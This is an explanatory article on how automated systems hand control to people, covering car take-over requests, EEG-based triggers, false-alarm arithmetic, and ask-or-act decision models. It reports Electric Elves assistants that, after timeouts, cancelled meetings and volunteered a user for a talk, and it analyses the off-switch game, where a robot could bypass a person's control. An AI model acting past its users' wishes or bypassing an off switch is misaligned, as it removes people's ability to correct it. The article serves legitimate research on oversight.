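# Automated Handover of Control to Humans, Unprompted or on Request

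## Two ways for a machine to give control to a person

Automatic systems fly aircraft, run chemical plants and drive cars for long stretches, but most still need a person to take control now and then. Either the machine or the person can start the transfer. Researchers have studied the choice between these two methods mostly in cockpits, control rooms and cars. It now also arises with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by using tools, for instance to run code or send messages.

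A single car trip can include both. The car is driving itself along a motorway while the driver reads. The software cannot follow the temporary lane markings at roadworks ahead, so the car sounds a chime and displays a message instructing the driver to take the wheel. It keeps steering for some seconds until the driver does. Past the roadworks, the driver switches the automation back on. A few minutes later, the driver looks up, is concerned by a lorry drifting in the next lane, and brakes, which switches the automation off.

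The transfer before the roadworks is an *unprompted handover*, because the machine started it without the driver asking. The transfer beside the lorry is a *handover on request*, a term that covers taking control, as the driver did there, as well as asking for it. Taking control from the machine by braking, turning the wheel or pressing a disconnect button is an *override*. United Nations Regulation 157 (2020), in force since January 2021, governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems and requires cars to provide for both kinds of handover. The driver must be able to override the system at any time. The system must hand the driving back safely and, if the driver does not respond, be able to bring the car to a safe stop, called a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*.

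### Control, ability, authority and responsibility

"Who is in charge of the car?" combines four questions. Whoever is steering and braking has *control*. *Ability* is having the skill and the means to steer and brake. The means include time and an up-to-date view of the road, so ability can be gained or lost within a minute. *Authority* is the right to decide who controls the car and to have that decision take effect. *Responsibility* is the duty to see that the driving goes well, and the blame if it does not.

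Ten seconds before the roadworks, the car has control. The driver has authority, since a touch on the brake would end the automation. The car will soon be unable to drive itself, and the driver may not be able to take over safely, because someone who has been reading does not know what is in the next lane. Responsibility depends on the law and the kind of system. Under United Nations Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist with steering and speed, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must watch the road throughout. A person can therefore bear all of the responsibility even when the machine has most of the control.

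Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, take three links between responsibility, control and ability from earlier work: responsibility motivates control, control brings responsibility, and ability makes control possible. They infer that whoever controls the car must also be watching the road. This makes handovers difficult, because software can transfer control to the driver instantly but cannot make the driver aware of the traffic as quickly. Drivers can also be wrong about who has control. A driver who lets go of the wheel because they believe the car is still steering commits a *mode error*, an action that would suit one state of the automation but is taken while it is in another.

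People disagree about whether the person must always have final authority over the automation, which is a common principle of "human-centred" design. *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) argues that this depends on the context. The best-known argument for that view, from William Rouse and quoted in *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), is that people who badly need a machine's help are likely to have little attention left for asking for it, so the machine may have to start the change. That is a good argument for letting a machine take work *from* an overloaded person. If anything, it counts against letting a machine give work *to* a person, who may have no attention to spare when the work arrives.

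### Taking turns, sharing, and changing the arrangement

In *traded control*, the person and the machine take turns controlling a task. Inagaki gives the example of an airliner's lateral and vertical navigation. Pilots usually handle both at take-off, may hand vertical navigation to the automation during the climb, often hand over both for the cruise, and may take one back for the descent. In *shared control*, the person and the machine act on the same task at the same time, as when a lane-keeping system adds torque to the driver's steering.

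Lu and colleagues draw the difference between traded and shared control as a circuit. Steering has two switches, one that connects the driver and one that connects the automation, and speed has another two. Under traded control, exactly one switch in each pair is on. Under shared control, both switches in at least one pair are on, and a pair of weights sets how much each side contributes. Handing over the steering means turning the automation's switch off and the driver's on. If both are off, nobody is steering, and Lu and colleagues do not count this as a driving state.

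Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as sharing control. When the driver steers and a computer holds the speed, Inagaki counts the arrangement as a kind of sharing, which he calls partitioning. Lu and colleagues do not, because each task still has a single controller. They differ only in how finely they divide the task of driving. The narrower definition is more convenient here because it makes a handover a definite event.

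The terms *adaptable* and *adaptive* describe who can change the arrangement. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, uses a taxonomy that Mark Scerbo published in 2001, in which only the user can start changes in an adaptable system, while both the user and the system can start them in an adaptive one. In the paper's experiments, the adaptive system read the electrical activity of the participant's brain and switched a tracking task between automatic and manual by itself. With the adaptable system, participants pressed a button whenever they wanted ten seconds of automation. *What to Automate* (2013) classes the aircraft autopilot as adaptable because the operator can adjust it at any time. By Scerbo's definition, that is true only of an autopilot that never disconnects itself.

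Under Scerbo's definition, an adaptive system can hand over control either unprompted or on request, while an adaptable system does so only on request. According to *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, some papers depart from this definition and say "adaptable" whenever something other than the automation starts the shift, even if a colleague starts it after noticing that the operator has too much to do.

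Some transfers of control fall outside adaptive automation. Inagaki describes pilots who have set up an automatic landing when the air traffic controller, because of strong winds, sends them to another runway that lacks the equipment for it. They disengage the autopilot and fly the approach by hand, over mountains and short of time. Inagaki calls this transfer from machine to people dynamic rather than adaptive, because no rule for improving performance or balancing workload caused it.

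### Six kinds of transfer, three of them to a person

Lu and colleagues sort transfers of control into six types by asking whether the transfer is mandatory, who starts it, and who controls the car afterwards. A transfer is mandatory if it happens because a rule requires it or somebody is unable to drive, and optional if it happens only because the driver prefers it.

| Who starts it | Who controls afterwards | Required? | Example from Lu and colleagues | Handover to a person |
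|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | Optional | Driver turns off cruise control on a quiet motorway | On request |
| Driver | Driver | Mandatory | Driver spots a failure that set off no warning | On request |
| Driver | Automation | Optional | Driver turns on cruise control | None |
| Driver | Automation | Mandatory | Driver falls ill and gives up the driving | None |
| Automation | Driver | Mandatory | Automation reaches its limits or detects a fault | Unprompted |
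| Automation | Automation | Mandatory | Car brakes by itself before a collision | None |

The stakes differ considerably between the two kinds of handover on request. A driver who turns off a working cruise control need not hurry, because the automation could carry on if the moment is wrong, but a driver who has spotted a failure is the last safeguard.

Lu and colleagues class every transfer that the automation starts as mandatory, reasoning that software follows the rules its designers built in and has no preferences to act on. A transfer can therefore count as mandatory just because a designer wrote a rule requiring it, even if the automation could have kept driving. For example, some traffic-jam assistants switch off when the driver's hands have been off the wheel for a set time, between about 10 and 30 seconds depending on the manufacturer. Designers have also proposed cars that hand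 back the driving from time to time just to keep the driver alert.

The line between the two routes can look blurred, because a car can also suggest a transfer. Lu and colleagues count a transfer that follows a mere suggestion as started by the driver, who still makes the decision. The practical difference is what happens if the driver does nothing. The automation carries on as before after a suggestion, but it will not be able to after the chime at the roadworks.

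The scheme's one real gap is that it covers only transfers that succeeded. Lu and colleagues classify transfers retrospectively because they consider a failed or intended transfer hard to define formally. This is reasonable for a taxonomy, but it leaves out cases where the driver never responds or the machine does not release control, which a safety engineer would most want to classify.

### Take-over requests and abrupt releases

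There are two kinds of unprompted handover. In one, the machine sends a *take-over request*, a signal for the person to take control, and usually keeps controlling for a set time. In the other, an *abrupt release*, the machine stops controlling without waiting for the person to accept.

Lu and colleagues draw the handover as a circuit with one switch for the automation and one for the driver. After a request, the automation's switch stays on while the driver gets ready. An abrupt release turns it off at once, and both switches stay off until the driver reacts. At 120 kilometres an hour, a driver who needs two seconds to react covers about 67 metres with nobody steering. The *take-over time*, from the signal or the event to the person's first controlling action, may be the same in both cases, but only a request gives the driver a margin in which to react.

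An experiment on one form is therefore weak evidence about the other, even though the machine starts the transfer in both. *Theoretical framework designing human centered automotive automation systems* also argues that the way control is transferred can improve matters in critical situations, even when the system has final authority. The form of transfer can also be badly suited to the circumstances. For example, if a traffic-jam assistant simply stops steering when its hands-off timer runs out, it gives the steering to a driver whose hands, by its own measurement, are not on the wheel. If the driver expected the car to keep steering, this is an *automation surprise*, an event in which automation does something its user did not expect or fails to do something the user expected.

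### The person at the other end

*Ironies of Automation*, a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of why people struggle to take over from machines. Writing mainly about process plants, Bainbridge argues that the central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution may be. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, which usually includes taking over when something has gone wrong. This takes more skill than average, but manual skill decays without use. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may therefore control the process like a beginner, pushing its output back and forth around the target. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. She also mentions a plant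 where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. This would be a handover on request without a fault, and in her account it reflects how much the ability to take over matters to operators who may need to use it.

Skills decay slowly, but even a skilled person can quickly fall *out of the loop*, meaning that they have stopped following a task because a machine performs it, and so are slow to resume it well. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over suddenly has no time for this. In an experiment that Endsley and Kiris published in 1995, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that reproduces specialist judgement. When the system failed, they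 were slower to make decisions, and this slowness was associated with poorer awareness of the situation. The researchers found that the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

It is less clear how far this is unavoidable. Lu and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that side effects such as poor performance after a failure grow with the degree of automation. But Christopher Wickens, one of that team, had reported in 2010 that more automation did not necessarily make people respond worse to failure. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013), written with Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, he suggested that intuitive displays and training for unexpected events might protect people. These findings are compatible because side effects can grow with automation on average even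 if good design avoids some of them.

An unprompted handover relies on the machine detecting its own limits in time and on the person being ready, while a handover on request relies on the person noticing the need and on the machine yielding control. Lu and de Winter (2015), in *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving*, add that whoever starts a transfer should know what the other side can currently do. The car therefore needs some estimate of whether the driver is awake and looking at the road, and the driver needs to know what the automation can handle on that stretch of road.

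A person who asks for control is more likely to be ready for it than one who receives it unprompted. Lu and de Winter call a transfer active when the side that starts it ends up in control, because that side has usually prepared itself, and passive when the other side ends up in control. A transfer to a driver is therefore active if the driver takes the wheel and passive if the car hands it over. However, Lu and colleagues point out that a driver can also take control at a bad moment, for example while following closely in a fast platoon of automated cars.

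The weakness of handover on request is that the person must first notice the problem. Bainbridge cited evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct. A person who is out of the loop is also unready if the machine hands over control, and unlikely to step in if it does not. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

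## How a system decides to hand over control unprompted

Before a machine can hand over control unprompted, its designers must choose what it will measure and which reading will start the handover. Researchers on adaptive automation call this the trigger. They have mostly studied triggers for the opposite transfer, in which a machine takes work from a busy pilot or air traffic controller and returns it when the trigger condition ends. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, point out that researchers have paid less attention to when automation should disengage than to when it should engage, even though unexpected autopilot disconnections have caused accidents.

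Feigh and colleagues sort triggers by whether the information comes from the operator, the machine, the surroundings, the task, or the time and place. For a handover to a person, it also matters whether a trigger concerns the machine's ability to carry on or the person's ability to take over, and most triggers concern only one of these.

### Operating limits and critical events

An operating limit is a condition beyond which the designers do not trust the machine to work. Temporary lane markings, which the software could not follow, were the limit that triggered the take-over request before the roadworks. Limits can concern the machine itself, such as a failed sensor, or its location and surroundings, such as a map position or a wind speed. They are easy to check, and a user can learn them.

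Limits don't cover situations the designers did not foresee, and they can also trigger a handover too late. *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (Prinzel, 2003) uses the aviation researcher Charles Billings's term "brittleness" for automation that works well in usual conditions but not near the edge of its operating range. A machine that keeps control up to its limit may therefore be performing at its worst when it hands over. Setting the limit further inside the operating range avoids this but causes more unnecessary handovers.

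A car that checks only its present surroundings discovers a situation it cannot handle only when it gets there. In *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020) propose predicting such situations in advance. Their design uses a simplified model of the world that includes features such as the car's speed and actions such as changing lanes. A planning program simulates where the car's current decisions will lead, and another program compares the predicted states with descriptions of dangerous situations and rates how critical the route is. If the car is heading for something it cannot handle reliably, the planner searches for another course of action, which may make the handover unnecessary. If it finds none, the car can ask the driver to take over earlier. The paper describes a concept and a planned simulator study but reports no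 results, and such a planner can foresee only what its simplified model can represent.

A critical event is a change that calls for a different division of work, such as an engine fire or the detection of a hostile radar. In a 1985 design for electronic warfare, Barnes and Grossman distinguished emergency logic, which lets the machine change the division of work without the operator's consent, from executive logic, which requires the operator's approval. Prinzel thought that monitoring the mission for such events might be the most accessible method with the technology of the time, but also reported the criticism that these systems track the operator's workload and performance poorly. For example, an engine-fire warning goes off whether the pilot is idle or already dealing with another fault.

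### Performance and models of the operator

A machine can also monitor the person's performance and change how control is divided when errors exceed a set standard. Prinzel describes an experiment in which air traffic controllers received automated help based on their performance on a secondary task. Mark Scerbo objected that such a system would be "entirely reactive". *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* likewise argues that by the time performance has measurably declined, the operator is already impaired.

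Assessing a driver is even harder when the system is deciding whether to give them control, because they aren't yet doing any steering that it could assess. A secondary task would supply data, but it would also give the driver one more thing to attend to.

Models of the operator are meant to predict what the person is doing or is about to do. Some are general models of how people process information, while others are specific to the job. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a helicopter cockpit system, rearranged its displays according to a model of the crew's active, planned and completed tasks. Models are attractive because they can predict future workload. For example, a model might show that the pilot will be busy in two minutes, so the system should hand over control now or wait.

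The system has to infer the person's current task without constantly asking, usually from their use of the controls. But someone who is thinking hard may touch the controls as little as someone who has stopped paying attention. Feigh and colleagues cite models that predicted whether a person was interruptible with only 78% accuracy, judged against the person's own reports, even with physiological measurements and a model of the task.

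Self-adapting automation also faces an objection of principle. Billings and David Woods, quoted by Prinzel, warned in 1994 that it could threaten the authority pilots need to fulfil their responsibility for the flight. The objection applies most clearly when a machine reassigns work based on its own estimate of the pilot's state. It has less force when the machine cannot continue, since somebody must then take over regardless of what the pilot would have preferred.

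### The EEG engagement index

Physiological signals can be measured even when the person is doing nothing visible. In *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) argue that this makes them useful, because people working with automation often do too little for their performance to be informative. Candidates include heart-rate variability, pupil size and eye blinks, but much of the work has used the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

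The best-known EEG measure for this purpose is the engagement index:

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

Each term is the power of the signal in one frequency band. *AttentivU* explains that the index is based on the assumption that beta activity rises with mental work, while more alpha and theta activity goes with lower alertness. If beta power is 6, alpha power is 8 and theta power is 4, all in the same units, the index is 0.5. If beta then falls to 5 and alpha rises to 9, the index drops to about 0.38.

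Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), who introduced this use of the index at NASA, tested several candidate formulas by using each to switch a task between manual and automatic control. They preferred this one because its switching pattern came closest to what control theory predicts. That is a reasonable test of a control signal, but it does not show that a high reading means someone is ready to take over.

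Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the work with 36 participants, who used a joystick for a tracking task whenever it was in manual mode. The computer calculated the index from four electrodes over a 40-second window and updated it every two seconds. In the main condition, the computer gave participants the task when the index fell and took it back when the index rose. Tracking error was about 8% lower than under the reverse rule, though performance data survived for only 18 participants. Prinzel and colleagues later found an advantage for switching based on the participant's own index over using someone else's sequence of switches. However, *Application of Physiological Self-Regulation and Adaptive Task Allocation Techniques* (Prinzel, Pope and Freeman, 2001) reports that an earlier experiment had found a benefit only at very low or very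 high workload.

Freeman's rule gives people work when their engagement falls. This makes sense if the aim is to keep someone alert with an easy task. For a handover on a motorway it would be the wrong way round, because the car would hand over the steering just as the driver's attention was fading.

A high reading is not clearly reassuring either. *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks* notes that researchers have used the index to measure attention, vigilance and workload, which are related but distinct. In one study in real aircraft, difficult flying raised the index, and pilots missed more of the sounds they were supposed to detect, presumably because flying took most of their attention. A threshold from one system also may not suit another, because laboratories define the bands differently. Freeman counted 13 to 22 hertz as beta, while *AttentivU* uses 11 to 20.

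### Why a simple threshold switches back and forth

Suppose a designer uses a single threshold on the index, so that the person steers when it is below 0.5 and the machine steers when it is above. Measurements are noisy, so if the person's true engagement is close to 0.5, the reading will cross the threshold repeatedly by chance. The handover also changes the person's engagement. Steering makes the person more engaged, which lifts the index above 0.5 and returns control to the machine. The person then has nothing to do and becomes less engaged, so the index falls and control returns to the person.

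This is negative feedback, in which a system counteracts any change in what it measures. Freeman expected it to produce more switches than positive feedback, where a rising index gives the task to the participant. With the beta/(alpha + theta) index, it did throughout three 16-minute trials. The rule responded only to whether the index was rising or falling, so even a small change of direction could trigger a handover. A control engineer would call this behaviour stable because the index stays within a narrow range, but the person experiences a series of handovers.

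The usual remedy is to leave a gap between two thresholds, a technique called hysteresis. For example, the person might get control when the index falls below 0.4, and the machine might take it back only when the index rises above 0.6. Designers can also set a minimum time between switches or average the signal over a longer period. All of these measures make the machine slower to respond when a switch is needed.

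According to *Toward a Hybrid Passive BCI for the Modulation of Sustained Attention*, the engagement index had proved unstable as a control signal in adaptive games. The paper's BCI therefore used thresholds calibrated during the experiment and a display whose colour changed gradually. Traded control of a car does not allow such gradual change, because the driver either has the steering or does not.

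### When most requests are false alarms

Even a good detector can produce mostly unnecessary handover requests if real needs are rare. Suppose a machine checks 100,000 times whether it should hand over control, and handover is really needed in 100 of those checks (0.1%). If the detector catches 95% of real needs and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other checks, it makes 95 necessary requests and 999 unnecessary ones.

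| | Real need | No need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine asks | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Machine stays silent | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 requests (about 8.7%) are warranted, so the person receives more than ten unnecessary requests for each necessary one. If the machine checked every two seconds, as Freeman's did, it would raise about 18 false alarms an hour. These might cluster, because successive 40-second windows share most of their data.

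Catching every real need would raise the share of warranted requests only to 9.1%. To make half of the requests warranted, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

Another approach is to use the detector where needs are more common. If a real need exists at 5% of checks near roadworks, 83% of the same detector's requests there are warranted. Combining detectors can also help. Suppose the machine requests a handover only when two detectors report a need, and each is as accurate as the first, with independent errors. About 90% of requests are then warranted, but the share of missed needs nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.75%. Real detectors would gain less, because the same glare or electrical noise can cause errors in both.

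A low share of warranted alarms may still be acceptable if each request causes little disruption and missing a needed handover could kill someone. It is much harder to accept if the system releases control abruptly, because a false alarm then leaves nobody steering a car that was driving safely.

### Whether to act, stop or ask

A system must use its detector's output to decide whether to hand over control. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* reviews a search-and-rescue system that fed an estimate of the operator's attention into a probabilistic decision method, which shifted authority between people and robots. Such methods compare the expected value of handing over with that of carrying on.

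In this example with invented numbers, a machine is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being good, worth +10, and a 40% chance of being bad, worth −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and stopping is worth 0. The machine can also ask a person, who gives the wrong answer at rate *e*. Asking reduces the value by *c* because of the interruption and the delay.

If the action is good, the person approves it with probability 1 − *e*, which contributes 6(1 − *e*). If it is bad, the person approves it with probability *e*, which contributes −4*e*. Asking is therefore worth 6 − 10*e* − *c*. If the person never errs and *c* = 0, asking raises the value from 2 to 6. If the person errs 20% of the time, asking is worth 4 − *c*.

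Suppose that each minute of waiting lowers the value of asking by 0.5 and that the interruption has no penalty. If the answer takes three minutes on average, asking is worth 2.5, which is better than acting, but if it takes five, asking is worth only 1.5, which is worse. The two options are equal at an average wait of four minutes.

The example assumes that the machine's probabilities are correct, that the person errs equally often on good and bad actions, that the loss from waiting grows steadily, and that a good action gains as much as a bad one loses. Under these assumptions, asking is better than acting whenever the chance that the action is bad exceeds *e* + *c*/10. A machine with a 90% chance of being right should not consult this person, even if the answer is instant and asking has no other drawback, because the person is wrong twice as often as the machine.

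When the stakes are high, stopping can be better than asking. If the bad outcome is worth −100, asking a person who errs 20% of the time has an expected value of −3.2, even before counting the effects of delay, so the machine should stop. Asking is worthwhile only if the person's error rate is below about 13%.

If a person can request a handover, the machine can also act at once while the person watches and, if the action is bad, stops it in time with probability *d*. This option is worth 2 + 4*d*, assuming that watching does not reduce the value, a stopped action does no harm, and the watcher never stops a good one. When *e* is 0.2, acting under supervision is worth more than asking if *d* exceeds (2 − *c*)/4.

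| Policy | Value | If an answer takes 3 minutes | If an answer takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act, with nobody watching | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and wait (*e* = 0.2) | 6 − 10*e* − *c* | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Act while watched (*d* = 0.25) | 2 + 4*d* | 3 | 3 |

With a three-minute wait, the watcher needs to catch only one bad action in eight for supervision to be better than asking. If answers are instant and asking has no other downside, the watcher must catch half. However, the assumptions favor supervision. A watcher who catches half of the bad actions but also stops a quarter of the good ones lowers the value of supervision from 4 to 2.5, the same as asking with a three-minute wait. Supervision also doesn't help when an action is over before anyone can react or causes harm that nobody can undo.

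### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a more general version of the decision. A robot is trying to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, bypassing the person's control. It can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

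If the person is rational, meaning they allow the action exactly when it benefits them, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the person blocks only harmful actions. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action will help or harm them. With the numbers above, if the person always answers correctly and asking has no drawbacks, the gain from waiting is 4, which is the harm the person prevents.

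This changes when people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. For a robot whose uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that the gain from waiting is

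Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

π is the probability that the person allows the action. E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action becomes more valuable, so it measures how closely the person's choices follow their interests. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The last part of the formula is the loss the robot would expect if those interventions were random. The robot should wait when its uncertainty and the person's judgement together outweigh that loss.

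In one model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Someone who errs 20% of the time when an action is worth plus or minus 10 would err only about 6% of the time if the stakes doubled. This favours deferring to people on important decisions. The assumption is doubtful for a driver who has two seconds to respond, since the most important handovers can also be the most hurried.

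Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so a designer cannot solve the problem just by making it very uncertain. Beyond that level of uncertainty, the robot has more incentive to wait but produces less value, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's irrationality. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates a preference, which the robot uses to estimate what they value. If the person is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it remains uncertain.

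The game has no penalty for waiting and no option for the robot to act while the person can still reach the switch, and both matter for handovers. Its result therefore supports asking people over bypassing them, but does not show that asking is better than acting under supervision.

### What to do when nobody answers

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe focus on the harm that waiting can do. They built Electric Elves, a set of software assistants for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each person had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give presentations. Friday often lacked information about its user's location or intentions, so it had to decide when to ask.

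The first version of Friday learned from examples when to hand over control. It recorded about a dozen facts about each situation, then asked users what they wanted done and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program called C4.5 turned the answers into two decision trees, one for choosing actions and one for choosing when to ask.

Early tests went well, but once Friday had asked its user a question, it waited indefinitely for a reply, even while colleagues sat in a meeting room because that user was late. The researchers then had Friday act alone if the user did not answer within five minutes. When the time ran out, one Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another, which had generalised too far from its examples, cancelled its user's meeting with the division director and volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. One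 postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that the method was too rigid. It treated a request as a single transfer of control, and it left out both the effect of delay on other people and the harm a bad decision could do. When a time limit expired, control returned to Friday even if Friday was no better able to decide than before. The rule that produced the 50 postponements was reasonable at each step but did not factor in the earlier steps.

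They replaced it with *transfer-of-control strategies*, planned sequences of steps. The strategy H(5)A gives the human five minutes and then lets the agent decide. A strategy can also include a step that gives the human more time, such as postponing the meeting once by 15 minutes. To value a strategy, the agent takes the quality of the decision each party would make at each moment, subtracts the harm done by waiting until then, and weights the result by the probability of an answer at that moment. Extra time is most useful when the chance of an answer is moderate, because it makes little difference if the human is about to reply anyway or is unlikely to reply at all.

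The agent should take control back when the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's decision over its own. If waiting does the same harm every minute and the person is equally likely to answer in any minute, an agent that had good reason to ask should never take control back. In the ask-or-act example, after ten minutes of silence the expected further wait is still three minutes, and asking is still worth 0.5 more than acting. A time limit makes sense only if each minute of waiting does more harm than the last, as when a room fills with colleagues, or if silence suggests that the person is not there.

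This also explains why no single time limit worked. Users took an average of five minutes to answer at their desks, an hour when Friday contacted them on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If the chance of an answer is constant over time, a five-minute limit expires before the user answers in 37% of cases at the desk and 92% on the handheld.

The later version of Friday calculated a strategy for each situation, and its rules prevented it from postponing a meeting four or more times. Users could also forbid it to act alone in particular circumstances. Over seven months in 2000 it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, and Friday itself usually made at least half of those delays. Scerri and colleagues report that its decisions were consistently sensible, but they did not run the old and new methods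 side by side. Their model also assumes that users who answer are always right, so it accounts for the harm caused by waiting but omits the human error that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse.

### Override and agreed handoff

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models both routes to human control together. While the machine is in control, the person can try to override it, which succeeds with probability *p*. The machine can also request a handoff, which always succeeds if the person accepts. The person and the machine share the aim of minimising the total cost of controlling the system and of switching.

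Let *h* be the burden on the person of taking over, *a* the burden on the machine of arranging a handoff, and *B* the expected benefit of having the person in control. An override imposes *h* and brings the benefit with probability *p*, so it is worth attempting when *B* is at least *h*/*p*. An agreed handoff imposes *h* + *a* and brings the benefit for certain, so it is better than an override when *B* exceeds *a*/(1 − *p*). An override can therefore be the best choice only if *p* is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*).

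In their example, *h* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.6. If *p* is 0.7, the machine should keep control while the saving is below about 0.43, the person should override between 0.43 and 0.67, and the two should agree on a handoff above that. If *p* is only 0.3, overriding is never the best option, and an agreed handoff is best once the saving exceeds 0.5. The machine therefore has more need to request a handoff when the person is less likely to step in.

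Banik and Hovakimyan tested the policy on a simulated drone descending to a target height, with a second automatic controller standing in for the human. Over 1,000 runs, their policy had an average penalty of 40.5 (lower is better), compared with 43.2 when the simulated human always had control and 45.6 when the machine always did. A simple rule that gave the human control whenever the tracking error exceeded a threshold did worst, at 55.3.

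They suggest that the threshold rule made unnecessary switches, but it averaged only 0.92 switches per run, compared with 1.8 for their own policy. Bad timing is a likelier explanation. In the model, the penalty for a switch grows with the square of the error, so a rule that waits for a large error switches when the penalty is highest.

The model is hard to apply to real people because it requires an estimate of *p*. Banik and Hovakimyan propose counting how often the operator overrides the machine when the machine has control and has not asked for help, and alerting the operator if the rate is too low. This method does not account for whether an override was needed, so an attentive operator who leaves a reliable machine alone would get the same low estimate as one who had stopped watching.

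## How a person takes control, and whether the machine yields

Banik and Hovakimyan's model uses a single probability, *p*, that a person who tries to override a machine will succeed. In practice, a handover on request has six steps, and each can fail differently.

| Step | Usual failure |
|---|---|
| The person notices a need to take over | They are looking elsewhere, or the automation hides the problem by compensating for it |
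| The person decides to act | They see the problem but expect the machine to deal with it |
| The person makes an input | They use the wrong control, or too little force |
| The machine recognises the input as a request | It treats the input as an accidental touch or a disturbance to correct |
| The machine yields | It keeps controlling, or stops and then starts again |
| The person learns that it has yielded | They think it is still in control, or do not know what state it left behind |

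If each of the six steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds about 74% of the time. The driver who braked beside the lorry probably completed all six in a second or two, partly because drivers already reach for the brake in an emergency. Other requests, such as a stop command to an AI agent, rely on an input the person has to remember.

### Noticing the need

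*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well operators detected automation failures. They detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. When they also had other tasks, those whose automation had constant reliability did substantially worse after about 20 minutes than those whose automation varied in reliability. It is reasonable for a busy person to stop checking something that has been right every time. This is a problem because designers usually automate a task so that people can do other things.

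Drivers are also more likely to look away from the road and do things unrelated to driving when a system steers and controls speed under their supervision. Vasta and Biondi (2025) found this in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, which combined 41 studies comparing such systems with manual driving, with 1,482 participants in total. Drivers' mental workload did not differ significantly, so a driver who feels as busy as usual may be attending to something other than the road.

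Researchers disagree about whether more automation makes people worse at taking over. The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems in 18 experiments by degree of automation. The degree rises as the machine takes on later stages of a task, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out an action, or does more within a stage. Routine performance improved as the degree rose, with an average rank correlation of 0.51. In the nine experiments that measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation broke down, performance worsened as the degree rose, with a correlation of −0.34. Christopher Wickens named this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

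The meta-analysis also reported a much steeper decline after breakdowns, −0.90, for experiments that compared automation that only informs people with automation that chooses actions for them. This result is the basis for its main practical advice, that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing actions. The advice may well be right, but the figure is weaker support for it than it seems, because only two of the six experiments in that group appear in the results with a measure of performance after a breakdown.

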